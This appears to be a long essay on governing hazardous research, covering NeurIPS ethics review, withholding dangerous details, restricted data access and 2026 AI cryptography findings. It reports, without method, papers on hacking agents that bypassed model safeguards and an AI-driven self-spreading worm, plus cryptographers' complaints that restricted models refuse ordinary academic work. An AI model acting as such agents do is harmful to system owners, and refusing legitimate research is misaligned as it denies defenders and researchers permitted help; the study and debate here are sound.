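| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | No count of rejections |

VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported the four rejections in 2020. The 2021 figures leave out a separate track for datasets, where the organizers rejected one paper partly on ethical grounds. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives figures that add up to 500 flagged papers, but the following year's organizers put the 2022 total at 474. The four most serious cases in 2022 were all dataset papers.

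The share of flagged papers fell from 4.4% in 2022 to 3.8% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could also mean that reviewers had become less attentive or were wrongly flagging fewer papers. In 2022, at least 103 of the flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical problem.

The most detailed evidence on how consistently ethics reviewers flag papers comes from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). Two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers appeared in both groups. The expected overlap from random flagging was about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882). The committees did better than chance, but when one flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time.

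The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. When two of them read the same paper, they disagreed about whether it had an ethical problem in about 26% of cases, and agreed that it had none in about 35%. The organizers also had to search for keywords late in the process to find papers that nobody had flagged, such as some on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. A dangerous paper that didn't use those keywords could easily have escaped notice.

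The process has still improved some papers. All eight that the organizers conditionally accepted in 2021 were eventually published. Other authors added documentation, discussed risks they had overlooked or restricted the distribution of data and code. Information hazards were a recurring problem, as some authors had found ways to attack systems already in public use but had not properly warned the people responsible before publishing.

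Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS cannot reject a paper. The conference's *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) reserves that decision for the program chairs, who run paper selection, and allows it only "in extreme cases". In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS (2026) keeps this rule, bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the affected system's disclosure procedures. NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's published status for violations of its code of ethics, even after the conference. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their work as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says it invited authors whose papers were rejected in the past to revise and resubmit them.

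### What other conferences require

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) brought back the separate impact statement in 2024, but gave authors a sentence they could copy. Authors who use it state that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encouraged authors to consider whether their paper needed more, but when they can copy a standard answer, it is hard to tell who has thought about the question.

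The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language technology, adapted the 2021 NeurIPS checklist for its shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. The system's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* says that an ethics section is optional and that many reviewers wrongly flag papers for lacking one. The main difference from NeurIPS is that ACL also has a standing ethics committee, which ACL's *Ethical review recommendations* describes as having three co-chairs who serve five years and six other members who serve three. The committee can remember how it handled earlier cases, whereas the people who run ethics review at NeurIPS often change from year to year.

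Some conferences rely more on encouragement. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss social consequences, as *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports.

Computer security conferences deal with attacks more directly. USENIX Security, one of the most selective, has required every paper to discuss ethics since 2025, and its reviewers can reject a paper if the authors have not dealt with serious ethical concerns. This requirement is easier to apply in computer security because most flaws have an obvious person or company to warn. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, points out that in AI there is often no one obvious to warn, for example when researchers find a way to make realistic fake videos.

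### The recommendations of 2020 and 2021

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations to three groups. NeurIPS had already introduced ethics review and announced its checklist, so later practices that match the recommendations may not have resulted from them.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report a paper's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power used | NeurIPS authors answer questions about most of these |
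| Researchers | Make it normal to discuss consequences | Hard to measure |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project | Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started reviews |
| Research leaders | Praise people who identify possible harms | NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward candor, but has no control over employers |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors engage with consequences | NeurIPS reviewers consider the checklist, but seldom have grounds to reject a paper over it |
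| Conferences and journals | Create a separate review for risky papers | NeurIPS has one, but its reviewers only advise |

Luccioni and colleagues report that the three organizations in the table cited the NeurIPS process as a reason for starting their own processes. If so, NeurIPS may have influenced research outside the conference more than its few rejections suggest.

Partnership on AI wanted the amount of discussion of risks to match the size of a paper's contribution. A paper reporting a minor improvement could cite an earlier discussion, while a paper reporting a breakthrough would include its own and concentrate on what the work made newly possible. The sixth recommendation was meant for papers that might be harmful enough to withhold, which could include minor improvements as well as breakthroughs. A small improvement to a technology already known to be harmful might bring it into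 wide use, and listing the familiar dangers again would not help. A separate review could instead consider delaying or withholding the paper.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which held two public consultations with Partnership on AI in May 2020, made six proposals: tools to help people make publication decisions, extra pages for discussing consequences, a network of peers, mandatory impact statements, a requirement to publish expected results, and changes to peer review. NeurIPS had already announced its impact statement and later added the extra page, but its 2026 checklist has no question about expected results. The institute also considered the risk that strict rules could create a "black market" for AI research. In machine learning, authors who dislike a conference's rules can already publish online instead.

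### Review comes late

By the time a conference receives a paper, its authors have finished the work and may have already made it public. NeurIPS allows them to post preprints under their own names before and during review. According to the 2024 schedule in Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), main-track papers were due on May 22, ethics review began on July 16, and authors received decisions on September 26. A preprint posted on the day of the deadline would have been public for 55 days before ethics review began. Rejecting the paper would deny its authors some prestige, but the finding would still be on the internet.

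Even a successful ethics review may not undo the release of a preprint. Authors can remove a dangerous detail from the final paper, but arXiv keeps earlier versions available. A conference could require ethics review before authors post a preprint, but many authors would probably object to waiting months while competitors published first.

Biologists often need money, a laboratory and special materials before they can do a dangerous experiment, which gives funders and institutions a chance to intervene. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorts laboratory work into biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. Partnership on AI has suggested that AI researchers could similarly sort their work by risk, with a publication strategy for each level.

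A US policy issued in May 2024 shows how funders can use this power. It required federally funded researchers and their institutions to identify certain dangerous work on germs and toxins before starting it, and to get the funding agency to approve a plan for reducing the risk. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make germs more contagious or deadly, until the new policy was ready. Political leaders can tighten or rewrite such rules quickly, and researchers may have to stop work while they wait for the details.

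Oversight at earlier stages of research has not settled biologists' disputes about publication either. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered removing parts of a paper on how bird flu could spread among mammals. In 2018 another journal published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, over the objections of microbiologists who feared that it could help someone recreate smallpox. The horsepox researchers worked in Canada with money from a drug company, so US funding rules did not apply to them.

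Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review applies early review to AI research. It began with grants from the university's institute for human-centered AI. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the university releases the money only after the review is finished. The process fills a gap left by the boards that protect human research subjects, which under US rules should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge.

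In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues report that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. They may have been reluctant to criticize a body that could hold up their funding, and the survey did not measure whether their research became safer. But a project's design is easier to change before the work begins, and an impact statement written at the end cannot change it.

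Funders have less influence over AI research than over biology research. Many useful AI experiments need only a few chips, and companies can pay for larger ones themselves. In the 2020 data from Ashurst and colleagues, 39% of papers had at least one author affiliated with a company. Companies also do much important work that they never submit to a conference, and only their internal reviews or the law could apply to it before it begins.

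### Objections and replies

The evidence from 2020 supports the complaint that many impact statements are empty. Authors trying to get a paper accepted have little reason to be frank about possible harms. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) therefore proposes that authors find and cite existing criticism of their kind of work, since the critics had less reason to play down the problems. This would work well for face recognition, which has many critics, but badly for a new hazard that nobody has written about.

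Seventy-five percent of the theory papers included some kind of statement, even though their authors could have declined. Ashurst and colleagues also found some thoughtful statements, and noted that authors had few examples to follow in the first year. These are good reasons to keep experimenting, but they do not show that a required paragraph prevents harm.

A detailed statement of a paper's risks could give readers ideas for misusing the research. Partnership on AI asks whether authors could submit their discussion of risks privately, but NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper.

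Authors and reviewers may also be unqualified to predict misuse. Partnership on AI acknowledges that few machine learning researchers have training in risk assessment. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, many from other disciplines, but their expertise did not match the problems flagged. Bias and fairness had 92 reviewers with relevant expertise for 34 flagged papers, while privacy and security had only 34 for 51 papers. None of the seven categories specifically covered weapons or the acceleration of AI. Partnership on AI has proposed a shared pool of security experts, social scientists and others who would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. This would bring in more relevant expertise, but the experts would still need to see a paper before it was public.

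Critics also worry that ethics reviewers will impose their politics, and some rules do depend on contested values. A researcher who thinks a democracy needs better weapons could reasonably object to NeurIPS's ban on research meant to make weapons more lethal. In 2020 a large group of researchers and other experts signed an open letter against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. They asked the publisher Springer to withdraw what they believed was an offer to publish it, and asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. Springer said it had only been considering the paper and had rejected it. People would disagree about whether the letter was a defense against harmful pseudoscience or pressure to put a whole topic off limits.

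The organizers of NeurIPS have answered such worries by limiting the reviewers' power. Bengio and colleagues describe ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and in 2021 it led to only one main-track rejection among 9,122 submissions. Luccioni and colleagues warn against burdening authors with rigid rules, partly because laws and ethical standards differ between countries. This restraint makes political abuse less likely, but it also means ethics review will rarely stop a dangerous paper. If a conference wanted more power over such papers without judging authors' politics, it could define a narrow class of hazards, such as working attacks on unpatched systems, and require authors to have those reviewed before they post a preprint.

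## What do researchers leave out of a dangerous paper, and does it help?

Because preprints appear before review, authors often have to remove the dangerous parts of a paper themselves. They may leave out a few prompts or nearly everything except the conclusion. Omissions can make misuse harder, but can also remove what honest readers need to check the result.

### From missing code to a bare conclusion

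The options below run roughly from the mildest to the most severe, and many papers combine several.

| What authors leave out | What a reader can still check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Code or prompts | Whether the method works when someone rebuilds it from the description | That the original code did what the paper describes |
| Details of the method | Whether the experiment was a fair test of the claim | The explanation of why the method worked |
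| Individual results, leaving only totals | Sample sizes, arithmetic and comparisons between groups | That the authors scored each case correctly |
| Hazardous data | Whether the method works on other data | Any result that depends on the missing data |
| Everything except the conclusion | Whether the conclusion fits other evidence | The finding itself |

How much an omission weakens a paper depends on what the paper claims. A study of how much AI helps beginners on average loses little by reporting only totals. A claim that no antitoxin works against a new toxin is much harder to check without the toxin's genetic sequence.

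In 2023, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* described an AI system that plans and carries out chemistry experiments. The researchers released a simpler version but withheld the full code, data and prompts until the United States develops regulations for AI in science. They also wrote that others could reproduce their results with existing tools. If they are right, withholding this material would not delay a skilled chemist for long, though it could stay private for years because the researchers don't control when the regulations arrive.

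*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of coded language that evades detection, restricts its data instead. The paper explains how the researchers built and analyzed their dataset, but only verified researchers with ongoing projects can request it. On the paper's checklist, the authors answered "yes" to whether they had disclosed enough to reproduce their main results. Readers without access can repeat the procedure with new examples, but they can't check whether the original ones support the findings.

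### Toxic molecules, a computer worm and GPT-4

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues reported that they had used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make or test any of them. They did the work for a Swiss government conference on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

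The article left out details of the approach. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that a Swiss government laboratory approved the article before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more details. Readers lost little, because the warning was about how easily someone could redirect such a model. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out that this warning does not depend on whether the molecules were really toxic.

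The omission may not have hidden much either. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours* reposts part of an interview in which Urbina guessed that someone with the right programming skills could build something similar in a weekend. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, argued that specialists already knew this was possible, and that a list of molecules doesn't solve the hardest parts of making a weapon. He worried more that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hinder useful research. The original paper attracted worldwide press coverage and a call from the FBI, so cutting the details did not prevent the attention hazard. Ekins later asked whether it should have been published at all.

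*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains its omissions in more detail. The researchers tested an AI-driven worm, malware that copies itself from one machine to another, on an isolated network of 33 machines. In a week it spread to 62% of them on average. Before releasing the preprint, the researchers consulted their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They withheld the source code, the structure of the system's reasoning and most details of its tools. For each detail, they considered whether others could still understand the threat without it.

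Readers can still judge how far the results apply. Every machine in the test had at least one weakness and none ran antivirus software, so a well-defended network would probably do better. But Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success largely to the software around the AI model, and outsiders cannot test that explanation because the software was withheld. If the explanation is right, though, they withheld the part most useful to an attacker, since anyone can download the kind of model they used.

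OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included many test scores but no details of the model's size, design, hardware, computing power, data or training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, but that he expected safety to become an important reason as models grew more capable.

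Outsiders could use GPT-4 and check many of the scores, but they could not check whether its training data included the test questions. OpenAI reported that parts of one test had accidentally ended up in the training data and dropped that test from its results, but readers had to trust that it had found every such case. The omissions also affect later research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that scientists' knowledge of a language model limits what they can conclude from studies that use it.

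### What 54 papers on hacking agents left out

Many authors never say why they withheld something. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, examined 54 papers on hacking agents. Of these, 31 recognized possible misuse, but only eight gave a concrete countermeasure. Happe classified each paper on 11 points, including whether it mentioned possible misuse, whether the authors released their code and whether they advised defenders, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then classified the papers as a check, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

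Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if researchers reported a flaw to those responsible, withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. They counted ordinary security advice separately.

| | Released code or attack prompts | Released neither |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 27 | 27 |
| Recognized that others could misuse the work | 19 | 12 |
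| Gave a concrete countermeasure | 4 | 4 |
| Gave a concrete countermeasure or ordinary advice | 11 | 7 |

Of the 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts, only four gave security as the reason, and withholding or restricting the code was their only concrete countermeasure. The other 23 said nothing about releasing code. The reasons may have been commercial, or the code may never have been prepared for publication.

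The papers that released something were more likely to mention misuse and to offer defenders at least ordinary advice. Missing code is therefore a poor sign that authors thought carefully about the danger. Nine papers described getting around a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer, who might have been able to fix the weakness. Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported, so the authors may have taken unreported precautions.

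### Can others rebuild the missing parts?

People can often reproduce a machine learning paper without its original code. One long-running effort did so for 162 of 255 papers, or 64%. Several groups replicated GPT-2 within six months, and DeepSeek took about four months to release a rival to o1.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but without the code itself. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that one research group had begun rebuilding the program from this outline. By December, MIT had introduced an open-source alternative, Boltz-1. MIT News describes a global race to build a version that companies could use.

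DeepMind had said it withheld AlphaFold 3's code and trained model to protect commercial interests. After scientists objected, it released the code for noncommercial use and offered the trained model to academics on request, according to Human Progress' *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Many skilled teams wanted AlphaFold 3, so a dangerous method that interests fewer people might stay hidden for longer.

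DeepMind withheld parts of an earlier model, AlphaMissense, for safety reasons. The model helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an ASBMB essay also published in Undark, supports this kind of partial release, arguing that scientists can still rebuild and test the model, while the time and expense stop bad actors from copying it quickly. But this works only if scientists are more willing than bad actors to pay for the rebuilding.

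AI agents could reduce that expense for both. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 recent machine learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that had released code, data and a trained model. The best rate was 27% for papers missing only the trained model, and 15% for papers without code. Each group contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole difference.

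These figures may understate the risk. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and one from Meta, but not the strongest closed models. The agents also had to match a published number, while an attacker needs only a method that works. But the figures may overstate the risk in another way, because few of these papers would have been vague on purpose, as a paper about a dangerous method might be.

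*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison by deleting functions (small blocks of code) from working programs. The best agent restored the experiment 36.5% of the time with one function missing, but no agent managed more than 9.6% with two missing. Newer models would probably do better. The agents also relied more on the paper's text as more code was removed, which suggests that withholding code works better if researchers also describe the method in less detail. However, allowing five attempts with one function missing raised one model's success rate from 35% to 48%, and an attacker who can see whether an attack worked can also keep trying.

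Rebuilding a program is easier for someone who can run the original. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether models can recreate whole programs without the source code when they can check their work against the original's behavior. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take a person an estimated two to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 scored 56% overall, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, though every model failed the most complex tasks. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

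Researchers who withhold their code but offer a public demonstration give others something to test a copy against. Models will probably also get better at filling gaps, so a description that is too vague to follow today might be enough in two years, and by then the researchers cannot take it back.

Removing hazardous data has a different weakness, because a model trained on the remaining data may still predict what was removed. Campbell, Herington and White (2026) tested this in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, using artificial data and data on a harmless property of molecules, how readily they dissolve in fat. They treated part of each dataset as dangerous. Deleting that part did not stop models from making predictions about it, but adding random errors to it made those predictions less accurate.

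The errors in the dataset could mislead honest chemists as well as poisoners, because chemists need accurate toxicity predictions to avoid designing harmful drugs. Campbell and colleagues hope to hinder individuals and small groups, but acknowledge that a government could produce its own data.

### Showing reviewers what readers cannot see

Authors can show a journal's reviewers material that they withhold from everyone else. Urbina and his colleagues made the details of their approach available during review. The reviewers of the 2023 chemistry paper could use the system through a website and check the paper's claims about it. By contrast, Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper, did not get the code despite repeated requests, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

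Giving a few reviewers access to withheld material can expose a false claim before publication, but readers usually learn only that the reviewers were satisfied. Reviewers who try a system through a website can see what it does but may miss a mistake in its code. If another team later gets a different result, it still cannot compare its method with the original. Authors could make the review more informative by stating what the reviewers saw and whether they ran it.

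The worm paper appeared as a preprint before peer review was finished, so its first readers could not rely even on that review. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network, which would let others test defenses. They are also working with their university on a way for vetted researchers to request the worm's code. If that works, researchers who had no part in the original review could check the results years later.

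## Can dangerous findings be shared with only a few people?

Giving the worm's code only to vetted researchers would be selective dissemination, which means sharing a finding only with chosen recipients, such as affected companies, trusted researchers or a government. The recipients can build defenses or check the work without the dangerous part becoming public. This works only if someone chooses the right recipients and they keep the secret. In 2026 AI companies tried selective dissemination with weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, and within days of the first official warning, experts were publicly guessing what the companies had found.

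### How restricted access works

One such arrangement covers data on toxins. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and other organizations reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that many of them got past the screening software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The team worked entirely on computers and helped the software's developers improve it before publishing. The article explained the problem and the fix but left out the most hazardous data and code.

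The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to the rest. Microsoft says applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the working software, so IBBIS can give applicants only what their project needs. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The terms also allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and allow another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

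Microsoft would find it harder to shut out a critic because IBBIS handles the requests. But a leaked file cannot be retrieved, even if the person who leaked it signed a promise, and asking for an affiliation puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. A skilled team could probably produce similar designs with public tools, so the scheme mainly keeps ready-made designs from people who could not produce their own. Any scheme like this also needs a way for rejected applicants to appeal. Navaie's rule for challenges to secrecy, under which a new committee hears the case, would work here.

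### The weaknesses in encryption

Websites, banks and messaging services protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, one common method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one yet, but engineers have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard even for such a machine.

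On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so people have to replace the affected methods instead of patching a few lines of code, and some devices may need new hardware.

The two companies said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not name the affected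 algorithms or say whether both had found the same weaknesses.

The government had issued its own warning on December 2. In a joint statement, the White House cyber office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, adding that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they could. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move, as Ma reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026).

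One foreign government has vouched for the discovery. The NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Whitehouse, too, saw no immediate threat. People who weren't briefed still have to rely on Whitehouse's word.

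#### Anthropic's published papers are a different matter

On November 30, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Many people confused these papers with the secret findings, but the two are unrelated, according to the joint statement. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that the papers propose a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions", and the papers do not improve the known attacks on mainstream lattice methods that use ordinary computers.

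Anthropic used selective dissemination here too, but briefly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it showed the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. Other experts could then assess the papers, and outside cryptographers concluded that they were interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Publishing was an easier decision in this case because nobody could carry out the attack.

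### Reports of a pause

On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work that might lead to breakthroughs in cryptography. On December 3, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused research at the NSA's request. None of the official statements up to December 5 mentions a pause.

Reuters gave more detail on December 6, in an article that Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

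The same sources described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these rules would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. It is also unclear whether the law would allow them.

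VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says the matter began with private talks in the summer. He reports that at least three companies told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause, though he could not establish whether all of them did. He considers the government's approach smart and proactive, but compares its hidden checks on unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

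The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to defend them against foreign spies, according to a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This is not a full denial, because an agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. DiMolfetta points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

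In a podcast released on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". The companies' joint statement the day before, however, had cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

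The limits on access to the findings are official. The evidence for the request to pause is several news reports, which the NSA has neither confirmed nor specifically denied. The clearance rules are at most a proposal.

### Would a pause keep the findings from rivals?

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. In a statement Lotz quotes in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026), the NSA says that foreign intelligence services are targeting the companies' "models, research, and people". If computing power is the main thing the companies lack, as VandeHei's account suggests, a stolen method would be most useful to a government with large data centers. Stopping the research, or confining it to a small team, leaves less to steal and fewer people for spies to approach.

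Critics reply that rivals can make the same discoveries themselves, without stealing them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The 2026 findings partly support him, since two companies found weaknesses separately and a third was making progress.

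One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to models' general abilities, not code-breaking. American companies may also be further ahead with models they have not released, and companies that pause keep what they have already learned.

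The risk of theft is a better reason to guard existing results than to stop new research. Good security can keep a method from a rival for months, which helps if people use that time to replace weak encryption. But the people choosing replacements need to know how much attacks are likely to improve, and pausing the research deprives them of that information.

### The cryptographers' objections

Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing an attack on a system already in use, because its users need time to assess the attack and respond. A pause would also slow the research that finds such attacks, and she opposes that. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed, and AI can now help them try harder. AI might also show the minimum computing an attack requires, which would help engineers choose safer key sizes. Goldwasser co-founded a company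 that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument is standard in cryptography.

Her distinction is harder to apply when anyone can use a public AI model to repeat the discovery. Keeping the finding secret then achieves little, so both companies have also restricted their models. On December 8, Anthropic prohibited customers from using Claude to "develop novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". The safeguards apply even to members of its Cyber Verification Program.

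In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) of the University of Michigan calls the safety concerns legitimate but argues that broad restrictions on using AI models would be a disaster for public cryptography research. He expects defenders to suffer first, because engineers could use these models to understand a new attack, find the systems it threatens and design replacements. They need that help most just after someone discovers a weakness. Colleagues have already told him that models are refusing to help with ordinary academic work, including some tasks they would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

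He also thinks large companies such as Google could probably negotiate access to less restricted models, but startups and independent researchers could not. Over time, he expects some American cryptographers to move to Europe and others to join AI companies, where their work would in effect be classified. The best foreign students would study elsewhere. Independent research in the NSA's field could then end, which Grubbs says the agency has sought at various times for half a century.

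These are predictions he made when Anthropic's safeguards were new. The company expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. But cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers, so the safeguards could block a large part of their work and barely change that figure. Anthropic says it may block some acceptable work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory.

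Grubbs's most convincing argument is about unequal access. If a restriction applies even to verified customers, an academic has no way to qualify, whereas IBBIS considers each applicant's identity and purpose. AI companies could review cryptographers in the same way, but they would be granting access to an ability rather than a fixed set of files, and could not know in advance what a recipient would discover with it. On December 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, instead proposed that companies might leave certain dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, to government institutions and national laboratories.

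### Safety advice can reveal the secret

The instructions defenders need also contain clues about the finding being kept secret. On December 2 the NSA published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for its most sensitive systems. Some of these methods are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The guidance did not say that anyone had weakened them, and it suggested that larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap.

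Experts immediately tried to infer the secret from this list. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected library of cryptographic code, inferred that the secret might be a way for ordinary computers to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. On December 7 the *New York Times* also identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

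Schneier's report does not necessarily contradict VandeHei's statement that the companies have not cracked encryption. Cryptographers often call a method broken when someone finds an attack faster than its designers allowed for, even if the attack is still impractical. The best general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A new attack that took 2^100 would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need around 40,000 years to complete it. Most readers of a headline about broken encryption would not know that the attack could still be impractical, and the companies have not published how many steps their attack takes.

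Recipients can also give away a secret by hinting at it. After Cloudflare, which protects many websites, received a briefing, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted on December 2, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Such warnings may be well meant, but each added recipient makes hints and leaks more likely. By the arithmetic Conjecture used for its own secrets, if 200 people know something and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 13%.

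The public was alarmed but had few of the facts. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. On December 3, NIST posted a short statement that expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them much faster. The statement named no algorithms and, as Soghoian reads it, did not address the secret findings. He worries that frightened organizations will replace their encryption without enough planning or testing and bring down important systems. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he thinks NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government.

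### Who gets to know

The toxin scheme has published terms, while most of the terms for the encryption findings are unknown to outsiders.

| | Toxin data | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Applicants with a suitable affiliation and purpose | No public way to apply |
| Who decides | A committee at IBBIS | The two companies, in consultation with the US government |
| What recipients see | Material from the tier their project needs | Not public |
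| Terms | A signed agreement, including secrecy | Secrecy, as Soghoian understands it |
| When secrecy ends | When the risk has fallen enough | No public date or condition |

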